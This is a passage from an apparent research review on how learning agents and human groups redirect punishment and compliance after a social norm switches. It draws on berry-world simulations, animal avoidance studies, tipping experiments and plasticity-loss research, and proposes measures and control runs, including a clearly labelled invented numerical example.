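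People rarely have such a mark to go by. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people who watch others punish certain violations can extract abstract rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

### Predictions for switches with and without marks

If the berry world switches its ban from red berries to green ones and the simulator begins to mark agents that eat green, punishment should redirect at once, even with frozen weights, because punishers respond to the mark. If training continues, hits on marked agents would jump at the switch, while nearly everyone is still eating green, and then decline as agents learned to avoid green berries. Hits would not rise slowly as they did in the original training, because the punishers would already have learned to punish marked agents.

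However, agents in a population that has complied for a long time seldom meet a marked neighbour, so they may gradually lose the habit of punishing. A standing second taboo that agents still occasionally break would maintain the habit.

Without marks, punishers would have to learn which act to punish. They would need to see a neighbour step onto a green berry and remember which one it was. They should learn faster than beginners because they can already chase and aim, but they would start out choosing the wrong targets. As with any hidden switch, they can discover the new payoffs only by firing at someone who has eaten green.

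Some of them eventually will, because the learning algorithm gives agents a small bonus for varying their actions, so trained agents still occasionally fire stray shots. Punishment should redirect later without marks than with them, and the delay should depend on how often agents hit neighbours they have learned to leave alone. The populations that punished most accurately under the old rule might therefore take longest to start enforcing the new one.

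### When eating the banned berry stops paying

An agent has no reason to give up green berries until its neighbours start to punish it for eating them. If the chance of being punished for eating one is p, the berry is worth 4 − 35p points on average, which falls to zero when p is 4/35, or about 11 per cent. Below that level, an agent gains by ignoring the new rule, so punishment has to redirect before compliance does.

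Compliance can still shift before every punisher has adopted the new rule, because a few early punishers could change the incentive for the whole group. An agent shares each episode with seven others. If m of them enforce the new rule, and each independently catches a share q of the violations it could punish, the chance of being hit at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^m. A single neighbour makes green unprofitable by catching just over 11 per cent of violations. If all seven enforce the rule, 2 per cent each is more than enough.

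Compliance lags behind a change in the incentive. If p is 15 per cent, the eater loses an average of 1.25 points per green berry, but most green berries still bring 4 points and no hit, so a trial-and-error learner may need many meals to notice the difference. If p is 90 per cent, the average loss is 27.5 points and almost every green berry brings a hit, which makes the difference easier to learn. Köster and colleagues make the general point that agents learn to comply faster when punishment is both swift and certain. After a switch without marks, p would climb slowly as punishers learned, so compliance should begin slowly and then speed up.

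The figure of 4/35 leaves out time in two ways. First, the agents discount future rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a hit that arrives 50 steps after the meal counts for only about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one, and the threshold rises to about 19 per cent. A delay of 100 steps raises it to about 31 per cent. Second, an agent that skips a green berry does not lose the full 4 points, because other berries grow nearby. If the detour takes up foraging time worth only 1 point, the threshold falls to 1/35, or about 3 per cent.

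Crowding affects both the delay and the chance of being hit. In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues ran groups of 6 to 10 players and found that group size changed how much the second taboo helped (F(4,58) = 3.14, p = 0.02). The benefit tended to be larger in larger groups, though it peaked at eight players. They suggest that agents in a crowded world see more violations and travel less far to reach a marked neighbour. If so, a switch should spread faster through a denser group, at least over part of the range tested.

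### Why agents are slow to discover that a ban has ended

An agent that avoids red berries never tests them, so it can easily miss the end of the old ban. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general problem the hot stove effect. They offer it as an alternative to the usual explanation that individuals and organisations resist change because of traits such as risk aversion.

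Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who pursues options it rates highly and avoids those it rates poorly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. After a rule switch, the agent overestimates green berries, but it keeps eating them and soon corrects the error. It also underestimates red berries, and because it avoids them, that error persists.

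In a rough calculation, an agent learns to avoid newly forbidden green berries much faster than it learns to eat newly permitted red ones. Assume a simple learner that keeps one estimated value per berry colour and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result, and neighbours that always punish a violation immediately. Green starts at 4 points, and each green berry eaten after the switch brings 4 − 35 = −31. The estimate falls to 0.5 after one berry and turns negative, at about −2.7, after two. Red starts at −31, and each red berry eaten after the switch brings 4. The estimate does not rise above zero until the 21st berry, and its negative starting value gives the agent no incentive to eat even the first. The neural networks in the berry experiment learn in a more complicated way, but they also need to eat red berries to get rewards from them.

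In the early 1950s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump a barrier to avoid a strong electric shock, and the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped. A dog that always jumps in time cannot discover that staying put has become safe. Avoiding a taboo berry is slightly different, because the agent has to refrain from an act rather than perform one. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, calls this passive avoidance. In his example, a hungry rat has learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter removes the food and electrifies the alley floor, the rat quickly learns to stay in the start box.

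Passive avoidance does not always last. In Solomon's survey, the effect of punishing a rewarded habit ranges from a brief pause to complete suppression, depending largely on how strong the punishment is, but also on whether the animal has another way to get what it wants. In a 1943 experiment that Solomon describes, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once the animals had stopped, the experimenters opened a new rewarded route, and the animals never used the old one again. Most of the experiments in which the effect of punishment wore off had offered no such alternative, so the animals had to risk punishment or go hungry.

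Solomon also reports an extreme case from preliminary observations in his own laboratory. The experimenters swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When they later offered only horsemeat, the puppies starved to death, although they eagerly ate pellets whenever these were available.

The berry world has the conditions that make avoidance last. A hit takes away almost nine times the reward a berry gives, and an agent that avoids red has plenty of other berries to eat. These conditions suggest that agents will keep avoiding red long after they have learned to avoid green. The comparison with animals has limits, since Solomon suggests that punishing an animal while it eats may make the food itself trigger unpleasant emotion. The agents would keep avoiding red without any such emotion if they had a low estimate of its value and never tested it.

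Their avoidance would probably not be permanent. An agent eats a berry by moving onto its square, so random moves will occasionally lead it to eat a red one. Denrell extends the hot stove effect to learners that sample a poorly rated option less often without giving it up entirely, as a forager does when it eats red berries only by accident. Such a forager should correct its estimate eventually, but slowly. An experimenter could test this by reducing the number of other berries in both the switched and comparison populations. Agents with fewer alternatives should eat red berries more often and discover sooner that they are safe.

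Without marks, agents that keep punishing under the old rule could prolong foragers' avoidance of red berries. While nobody eats red, agents that used to earn 15 points for hitting red-eaters cannot discover that they would now lose 20. When a forager eventually eats a red berry, a neighbour that sees it may still punish it. The forager then has new evidence that red is forbidden, and the punisher may need to lose points several times before it stops. With marks this should not happen, because the forager stays unmarked and trained neighbours leave it alone.

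## When the group's own punishments define the violation

In the berry and altar worlds, the simulator rewards agents for punishing certain acts, so an experimenter can change the rule by editing a few reward values. Most human groups have no outside party setting such rewards, and a violation is whatever the members tend to punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn the rule from one another's punishments. The study did not test a rule switch, but one would be difficult in this design because members learn whom to punish from the group's past punishments.

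### How an agent learns what its group punishes

All agents in a group receive the same public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the simulator logs an opportunity to punish. It records firing as disapproval and holding fire as approval, along with the image the agent saw just before it chose. Vinitsky and colleagues liken the record to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars could all read and write to.

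Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network separate from its policy. The classifier takes an image and outputs the probability that the group would punish in that situation. Because it works from a single image, it can learn only rules whose violations leave a visible trace. The simulator provides this trace by colouring each agent according to the work it last did.

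Punishments are rare, so the training procedure gives them extra weight. Each update draws 32 punishments and 1,024 opportunities that agents passed up, and averages the error over each set separately. A well-trained classifier's output therefore exceeds 0.5 whenever a situation is punished more often than average, even if agents in that situation usually escape. Suppose agents fire at 10 per cent of all the targets they could hit, but at 20 per cent of the green ones. The classifier will label being green a violation, even though four out of five green targets go unpunished. A slight tendency in early, nearly random firing can therefore grow into a rule.

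The classifier influences behaviour through an added reward, on top of what the agent earns in the game. If Ψ(o) is the classifier's output for observation o, firing at another agent brings

- +α if Ψ(o) ≥ 0.5
- −β if Ψ(o) < 0.5

and holding fire brings nothing. In the planting game, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. The policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no verdict as an input. The agent earns no added reward for its own good conduct, so it learns to comply only because others hit it when it doesn't.

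### What the groups learned

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. One was a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the planting game that the altar world is also based on. In the other, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, and apples grow well only if the group clears mainly one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier and no added reward.

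In 20 runs of the planting game, the groups with classifiers devoted more than half of the berry sites on average to a single colour and earned more than the baseline groups, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. In ten runs of the cleaning game, the groups with classifiers concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. They fired the beam about as often as the baseline groups in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from using it differently.

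Chance partly determined which rule a group arrived at. Some groups settled on blue berries, although no agent preferred them. Most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million steps of training. Over the next 400 million, one run fell back into free-riding and a few others shifted slightly.

However, this stability required stopping the classifiers' training after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When Vinitsky and colleagues let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then declined. They suggest two possible causes for the decline. Once agents stop committing a violation, the record no longer contains examples of it, so the network may stop classifying it as punishable. Or agents that cooperate may still receive stray punishments, from which the classifiers learn to treat cooperation as a violation. The weighting of punishments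 would make the second problem worse, because some situations will always attract more punishment than average, however rare punishment becomes.

### How an old rule sustains itself

Freezing the classifiers makes a rule switch almost impossible. If a frozen classifier classifies green as a violation, the added reward will favour punishing green whatever the rest of the group does. A classifier that keeps training could learn a new rule, but in the cleaning game such classifiers did not keep the group cooperating under the old rule.

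Suppose a researcher solved this problem and had a group that stably planted red and punished green. Since there is no payoff to edit, the researcher would have to change what the agents predict their group will punish, most directly by reversing every classifier's output for red and green. A policy that has learned to fire when the output is "yes" could then switch targets at the next encounter, even with its own weights frozen. But colour and output agree for most of training, so the policy may have learned to fire at green agents without using the output. It would then keep hitting them and lose 0.4 points each time until it relearned.

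Compliance would lag in either case. The classifier labels the agents in view but does not indicate what to plant, so an agent would have to learn from being hit that red was no longer safe.

Suppose the experimenter reverses only two of the 16 classifiers. Those two agents start to hit neighbours that plant red. The other 14 still hit anyone that plants green, including the two dissenters if they follow their new rule and plant it. At the next update, all 16 classifiers train on a record that consists mostly of punishments for green. The 14 unchanged classifiers still label green a violation, and the two reversed ones gradually return to doing so. The group keeps punishing green because it has punished green before, and this changes only if enough agents deviate together and persist.

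### The length of the record and the number of agents told

A simple model shows how long the old rule could survive. Suppose agents use a public record of the last W steps and treat as a violation whichever colour was punished more often per encounter. At the switch, the experimenter tells a share s of the group that red is now punishable and green is allowed, and these agents follow the new rule regardless of the record. Everyone punishes every violation they meet. Red and green targets are equally common throughout, which the experimenter could arrange with scripted targets.

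After t steps, a fraction t/W of the record dates from after the switch. It shows punishment in st/W of the encounters with red agents and 1 − st/W of those with green ones. The record turns against red when the first figure overtakes the second, which happens at

t = W/(2s).

With a record of 10,000 steps, the uninformed agents switch to the new rule after about 5,600 steps if the experimenter has told 90 per cent of the group about the change, and after about 6,700 if the experimenter has told 75 per cent. If fewer than half the agents are informed, the record never shifts to favour the new rule. Halving the length of the record halves the delay but doesn't reduce the share of agents who must be informed for the switch to happen.

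Vinitsky and colleagues' agents retain past sanctions as a fading trace in their classifiers' weights rather than in a fixed-length list, so a slower learning rate would act like a longer record. The model also assumes that informed agents keep hitting red agents. If informed agents kept the added reward, each would lose 0.4 points for every red agent it hit while its classifier still classified red as approved, and could earn 0.2 by going back to hitting green ones. An experimenter would therefore need to script the informed agents or remove their added reward.

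Private records change the outcome because some agents can then see a misleading sample by chance. If 40 per cent of the group follows the new rule and an agent judges by the last five encounters it saw in which the two rules disagreed, there is about a 32 per cent chance that most of them favoured the new rule. With 51 such encounters, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Each agent that changes sides makes further changes more likely, so a determined minority could convert a group with short private records, though the group could revert just as easily. In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves earned more than the baseline but less than agents with the public record. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that having fewer examples makes the norm noisier and harder to learn.

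### Revising a written rule while the system runs

The delay is different when the rule is an explicit text outside the agents. In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) designed a system in which software agents can ask for changes to the formal rules that govern them. When an agent's action leads to a state that is undesirable under the rules, the agent sends a report to a synthesiser, a special agent responsible for several ordinary ones. The report describes what the agent tried, what happened, what it had expected and why.

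The synthesiser takes a short history of the incident, with at most three states before the action and three after it. A symbolic learning program then searches for a revision of the rules that would make the requested action acceptable. The other synthesisers vote on the proposal. If a majority approves, another agent, the Oracle, compares it with a list of unacceptable revisions and makes the final decision. If the Oracle approves, the new rules replace the old ones and the system informs the agents.

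Agents in this system don't infer rules from past punishments, so those punishments cannot keep an old rule in force. A single request can start a rule change, and how long the change takes depends on search, voting and approval. The change is fast partly because Morris-Martin and colleagues programmed the agents in their demonstration to obey whatever rules were in force. Agents that learn would still have to change their habits after a new rule was announced. The approval process can also fail, because each synthesiser sees only what its own agents report and may propose a revision that suits them but harms the system as a whole.

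### Harmful and outdated norms among people

People can also learn from punishment to support a rule that benefits nobody. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), 232 people played an investment game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 30 units of money and could pay up to 20 into a group account. In one version, each unit paid in returned a total of 0.8 units to the group, so contributing made the group poorer. In another, it returned 1 unit. In half of the groups in each version, a player could also punish another member by paying 1 unit to take 3 from them.

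In the wasteful version, players contributed 3.4 units per round with punishment and 0.7 without it (p = 0.007). In the neutral version, the figures were 5.6 and 1.6 (p = 0.002). Members who contributed more than their co-players did most of the punishing, and those who contributed less received most of it. But punishment does not seem essential, since Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that inefficient contributions also increased when members could reward each other.

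Abbink and colleagues then showed other people the rules of the wasteful version and paid them for correctly guessing the most common opinion about each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Thirty of the raters also saw 19 rounds of a real group's play with punishment. The more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing (ρ = −0.665, p = 0.0001). The classifiers also treat punishment as a sign of disapproval. But the correlation doesn't prove that people do, because groups that punished more may also have contributed more, and the raters could have been responding to the contributions.

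The norm in that experiment never became outdated, unlike the one in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020). The researchers divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In every period, students were paired at random and each chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, and all the societies settled on it. Individual preferences then switched to green at random times until everybody would have earned more from green. The students knew how this process worked, so they had no reason to think that others still preferred blue.

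Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for the one whose choice was rarer in the society. Let b be the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p the maximum penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the share q of people choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − q)² and someone who chooses blue expects to lose pq², where q is now the share choosing green. Green is the better choice once b exceeds the difference, p(1 − 2q), or in other words once

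q > 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold. If change brings no benefit, the threshold is one half, as it was for the agents judging by a shared record. A benefit lowers the threshold, and a heavier penalty moves it back towards one half. Some people will deviate before the threshold is reached because they expect others to follow, but simulations predicted that too few would do so to reach a threshold above about 35 per cent.

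The results matched this prediction in 23 of 24 societies.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Greater benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline condition, the share choosing green never rose above 20 per cent, according to the experimenters' VoxEU column, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. The condition in which members set the penalty is the closest to a group whose own sanctions define the violation. Lower penalties would have made change easier, yet members raised them over time. At first, those who still preferred blue set high penalties. Later, people who preferred green did the same to avoid losses from a messy transition. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot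 from a mismatch.

The classifier agents lack this motive because they cannot foresee the losses a transition would bring or try to prevent them. A human group may therefore keep an outdated rule even when nobody is mistaken about what the others want. But the comparison is limited because the penalties fell automatically on mismatched pairs, so nobody had to judge another person's act and decide to punish it.

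### Why norms moved faster under lockdown

The perceived norm about seeing friends reversed within about a week when France imposed a lockdown in March 2020. In *Perceived Social Norm and Behavior Quickly Adjusted to Legal Changes*, Casoria, Galeotti and Villeval (2020) invited 447 volunteers to answer the same questions every week from 18 March to 24 June. Participants rated how appropriate it had been for someone to invite friends to dinner the week before, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and earned money if they gave the most common answer. They also reported how often they had visited friends or family, from 0 (never) to 4 (every day).

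| | Before lockdown | First week | Last week | First week after | Final week of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a dinner invitation | 0.63 | −0.65 | −0.53 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Frequency of visits | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 1.82 |

When the lockdown ended, visits recovered faster than approval. In the first week, the frequency of visits closed about four-fifths of the remaining gap to its earlier level, while the approval rating closed only half of its gap. People seem to have resumed the behaviour before they fully stopped regarding it as wrong. The comparison is rough because the two questions were about different acts, visiting and inviting.

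Participants gave the "before" rating on 18 March, after the lockdown had begun, for a dinner held a week earlier. The initial drop therefore shows that they judged each dinner by the law in force when it took place, but not how they would have rated such dinners before the law existed.

Unlike a tipping process, a change in the law is announced to everyone at once and has a set date, so nobody has to go first. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that early movers are often worse off for going first, even when people share reasons to change. In the experiment of Andreoni and colleagues, most of those who led the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

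Some of the other conditions support this explanation, because they kept the threshold at 43 per cent and changed only what people knew. A poll of preferences led to change in five of six societies, and public information about what most people preferred did so in four of six. The total in the later column is ten of these twelve societies rather than nine, but the baseline had none. Showing people each other's choices more quickly helped in only one of six societies and reduced the number of attempts at change. Seeing others' choices sooner mostly confirms that they still follow the old norm, much as the shared record does for the classifier agents.

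Unlike an announcement alone, the lockdown was also backed by police enforcement and fear of a deadly disease. By the end of April, the French police had carried out 20.7 million checks and issued 1.1 million fines. Casoria and colleagues argue that fear for one's own health cannot explain the pattern, since participants' concern declined during the lockdown. Participants still gave a high rating to dinners held in the week of the president's first appeal for distancing, before the ban. But the law covered the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and participants may have worried about infecting others.

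*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) reports stronger norms about hand washing but no robust change in most others. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, a 30-day study, norms that developed under a higher risk of collective loss were more resistant to erosion when the risk changed.

For the classifier agents, the nearest equivalent of a law would be an altar that showed the new rule to every agent at once. No agent would then have to switch first, but the classifiers would still retain what they had learned from earlier punishments. If agents weighed the altar and past punishments equally, many would hesitate until the record of punishments reflected the new rule. An experimenter who wanted a fast switch would have to clear that record when the altar changed, or train the agents beforehand in groups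 where the altar was a better guide than past punishments.

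## Measuring how fast agents redirect

Punishments become rarer as a group learns to comply, even if its members punish every violation, so a low punishment count could mean either good compliance or weak enforcement. To tell which after a rule switch, an experimenter has to divide punishments by the number of chances to punish, and violations by the number of chances to commit one.

### From counts to rates

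Suppose foragers eat red, green and blue berries, all harmless and equally nutritious. The rule bans red before the switch and green after it, and never bans blue. Each agent carries the colour of the last berry it ate instead of a mark.

An agent has a chance to eat a berry when it stands next to one, and a chance to punish when another agent is within range of its beam. For each colour k, let

- V(k) = berries of colour k eaten ÷ chances to eat one
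- P(k) = hits on agents of colour k ÷ chances to hit one

After the switch, V(green) is the rate of violations under the new rule, and V(red) is the rate at which agents do what only the old rule banned. The redirection of punishment is the difference

D = P(green) − P(red),

which runs from −1, when agents hit every red agent and no green one, to 1, when they do the opposite. A value of zero can mean that agents hit both or neither, so the experimenter should also report the two chances separately.

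Perseveration also needs two measures, one for avoidance and one for punishment. The avoidance measure is 1 − V(red)/V(blue), which is 1 if agents never eat red and 0 if they eat red as readily as blue. The punishment measure is P(red) − P(blue). Subtracting P(blue) corrects for stray shots.

An agent that can discover a hidden rule switch only by being penalised has to commit at least one violation. *SCENE* (2026), which tests whether language models pick up the norms of a group chat, allows for this by dividing the number of violations after the first by the number of actions after the first violation. A score of 0 means the model never repeated the violation, and a score of 1 means every later action was also a violation.

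Experimenters commonly turn these rates into speeds in two ways. The half-way time is how long a measure takes to cover half the distance from its value before the switch to its final value. The criterion time is how long it takes to reach a fixed level chosen in advance, such as V(green) = 0.10. A group that ends up complying badly can still have a short half-way time, because the half-way point depends only on the group's own values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) combines the two by counting the steps until average utility returns to 90 per cent of its level before a sudden change in norms. Under that definition, a group with low average utility before the change has a lower level to reach.

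Savings are the share of learning time that earlier training spares an agent:

savings = 1 − (criterion time after the switch ÷ criterion time from scratch).

Negative savings mean that the earlier training slowed the agent down. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a criterion by comparing areas under learning curves. In *MEAL*, a set of cooperative cooking games for agents that face one task after another, they report (A − B)/(1 − B), where A is the area under the agents' learning curve and B is the area under the curve of agents without earlier training.

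The size of the initial disruption is a poor measure of any of these speeds. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), two kinds of change to an agent's environment caused almost equal initial drops in score, of 36.0 and 36.6 points, but these drops did not indicate how much loss remained several tasks later.

### An invented example

The following counts are invented. Each period lasts 10 million steps and gives the group 1,000 chances to eat berries of each colour. In every period the agents eat 600 blue berries and hit 8 of the 400 blue agents they meet.

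| Period | Green berries eaten | Red berries eaten | Green agents hit, of those met | Red agents hit, of those met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 600 | 30 | 8 of 400 | 16 of 20 |
| 1 | 570 | 30 | 76 of 380 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 | 480 | 30 | 192 of 320 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 300 | 60 | 160 of 200 | 8 of 40 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 | 72 of 80 | 6 of 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 36 of 40 | 4 of 80 |
| 6 | 30 | 150 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 100 |

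The rates follow by division.

| Period | V(green) | V(red) | P(green) | P(red) | D | Perseveration in avoidance | Perseveration in punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.78 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
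| 4 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Including the blue agents, the group lands 32 hits before the switch and 31 in period 6, so the raw count barely changes. But hits on green agents fall by 91 per cent between periods 2 and 6, while the chance that a green agent is hit rises from 60 to 90 per cent.

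The speeds are estimated by placing each value at the middle of its period and joining the points with straight lines. D, which tracks punishment, reaches its half-way value of 0.035 about 14 million steps after the switch. V(green), which tracks compliance, reaches its half-way value of 0.315 after about 24 million, so punishment leads by 10 million steps. With criteria of D = 0.5 and V(green) = 0.10 instead, punishment takes 23 million steps and compliance about 38 million, a lead of 15 million.

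Suppose that beginners who learn the green rule from scratch take 92 million steps to reach the criterion for punishment and 96 million for compliance. Savings are then 1 − 23/92, or 75 per cent, for punishment and about 60 per cent for compliance. The compliance criterion needs an extra condition, such as requiring V(blue) to be at least 0.5, because beginners who wander at random eat little of anything and might otherwise pass at once.

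In this group, the old rule affects what agents eat for longer than it affects whom they punish, so a single figure for perseveration would hide the difference. Agents have almost stopped punishing red-eaters by period 5, but in period 6 they still eat red only a quarter as often as blue.

Dividing by opportunities gives a less precise estimate the better a group complies, because there are fewer offenders to punish. Before the switch, P(red) is based on 20 encounters. Even if these were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 58 to 92 per cent. Experimenters can get as many encounters as they need by using scripted offenders or the single-object rooms of Köster and colleagues.

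### Control runs

Four comparisons help to show whether a change in these measures is due to the rule.

| Control run | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | Keeps the ban on red for the same number of extra steps | Changes that would have happened anyway, such as a relapse into random punishment |
| From scratch | Trains new populations with green banned from the start | The possibility that agents switch fast only because green is easy to learn |
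| Switch back | Restores the ban on red once agents follow the green rule | An effect of one particular colour or direction of change |
| New scenery | Recolours the ground or moves the berries but keeps the ban on red | A general disturbance that any sudden change would cause |

The experimenter can create the run without a switch by copying a trained population and changing the rule for only one of the copies, so that both have the same history. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) shows why such a comparison is useful. Agents that inferred their partner's character played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the partner's behaviour changed abruptly after 25 rounds. Their choices improved afterwards and were better than those of agents without the inference, but they still lagged behind agents whose partner had not changed. Without that last comparison, the improvement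 might have been mistaken for a full recovery.

When experienced agents learn a new rule faster than beginners, the difference reflects everything they already know, including how to walk and aim. A population that has foraged for just as long without any rule is a useful extra control, because it has most of the general skills but no practice in following or enforcing a ban.

Switching back also tests whether agents have kept anything of the old rule, which they have if they return to it faster than they first learned it. Using the same two rules repeatedly also avoids confusing faster recovery with easier tasks or changes. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, average scores after successive changes rose from 68.6 to 70.5 and then 72.5, but the tasks and the changes differed each time, so the later ones may have been easier.

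### What alters speed apart from the rule

Trained agents explore less than beginners. An agent that accidentally steps onto a red berry at one in 100 opportunities needs about 100 opportunities on average to find out that the ban has ended, while an agent that does so at one in 1,000 needs about 1,000. Two agents that learned the old rule equally well can therefore differ tenfold in how soon they find out. The experimenter should record how random the agents' choices are at the switch and compare populations with similar levels of randomness.

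Old experience can also remain in the training data. Some algorithms learn from examples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. If the buffer holds the last B steps, a share 1 − t/B of it still predates the switch t steps after the rules change. A simple learner might value each colour at its average reward in the buffer. If meals of each colour are spread evenly over time and neighbours punish every violation at once, the berry world's payoffs make green worth 4 − 35t/B, so it becomes unattractive once 11 per cent of the buffer is new. Red is worth −31 + 35t/B and does not become attractive until 89 per cent is new. A large buffer would therefore prolong avoidance of red far more than it delayed avoidance of green. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a remedy for agents that receive no signal that rewards have changed.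 Old data should matter less for Köster and colleagues' agents, which learn from a queue of recent play in 64 simultaneous games.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, affects every measured speed. Köster and colleagues set it to 0.0004. Many training schedules lower the rate over time. This puts the switched population at a disadvantage, because beginners start at the full rate. Savings could then be negative even if the earlier training did no harm. Keeping the rate constant, or giving both groups the same rate from the switch onwards, removes the problem.

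How quickly agents redirect also depends on how often they meet. In Köster and colleagues' 33-by-12 grid, a forager has five potential punishers in a group of six and nine in a group of ten. If encounters increase in proportion to the number of potential punishers, agents in the smaller group need 1.8 times as long to gather the same experience. Plotting behaviour against the number of encounters instead of time largely corrects for this. *PRECEPT* (2026), which changes the correct solutions that software agents learned in training, plots recovery this way over four encounters with each problem. It also checks that more than 93 per cent of the solutions changed.

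### Loss of plasticity

Neural networks can also become worse at learning new tasks after long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network does worse on old tasks. A network that has lost plasticity would respond slowly to a rule switch, regardless of what it had learned about the rule.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. In another experiment, the researchers gradually added new classes of image and compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes.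 The older network was better at first, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5 per cent lower, so savings had turned from positive to negative.

Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated ant to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one. When they kept the friction constant, performance still collapsed after about 3 million steps, and by 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. Long training under one unchanging rule may therefore damage a population before the experimenter switches anything. The step counts do not carry over directly to the berry world, which uses a different algorithm and task. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reported that two other standard algorithms, DQN and Rainbow,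 could lose their ability to learn.

Groups of agents can also lose some of their ability to learn, though perhaps less than single agents do. Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated cooks on ten kitchens, repeating the set up to ten times, for a total of about 10 billion steps. Their measure of lost learning performance, which is zero for the first pass, rose to 0.166 after three passes and 0.201 after ten. The share of inactive neurons rose from 41 to 51 per cent. They describe this loss as notably smaller than in earlier work and suspect that having a separate output layer for each task protected the network. Agents facing a rule switch would normally lack this protection, because they use the same outputs before and after.

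Plain continued training in the same kitchens also produced negative transfer to new tasks. The score relative to beginners was −0.32 in the easiest kitchens and −0.59 in the hardest. Lost plasticity is one possible reason, but habits that suited the previous kitchen may also have interfered. Either could also explain negative savings after a rule switch.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent of switching back to an earlier rule in *Stagnant Neuron*. Two agents learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first. Their error settled at a higher level than it had the first time, the learning signal shrank almost to zero and the weights had grown large. In a combat game, agents that returned to a task they had mastered did worse than beginners with the same training budget. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to neurons whose updates are tiny relative to their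 weights, concentrated in a mixing network that combines all the agents' values into one. Köster and colleagues' agents learn independently and have no such network, so the problem may affect them less.

Switching the rules at a different time may not avoid the problem of plasticity loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that the loss was most pronounced early in training, and that random noise could speed it up in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that how widely a PPO agent varies its actions as it explores significantly affects the loss. An experimenter who changes exploration to make populations comparable may therefore also change how well the agents can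 learn.

An experimenter can test whether trained agents have lost plasticity, the general ability to learn, by changing something unrelated to the rule, such as which berries are nutritious, and comparing how fast they and untrained agents adapt. If the trained agents are slower here too, their slow redirection is weak evidence of attachment to the old rule. The finding that punishment redirects faster than compliance is probably more robust than either speed alone, because one network produces both behaviours and a general loss of plasticity should slow both.

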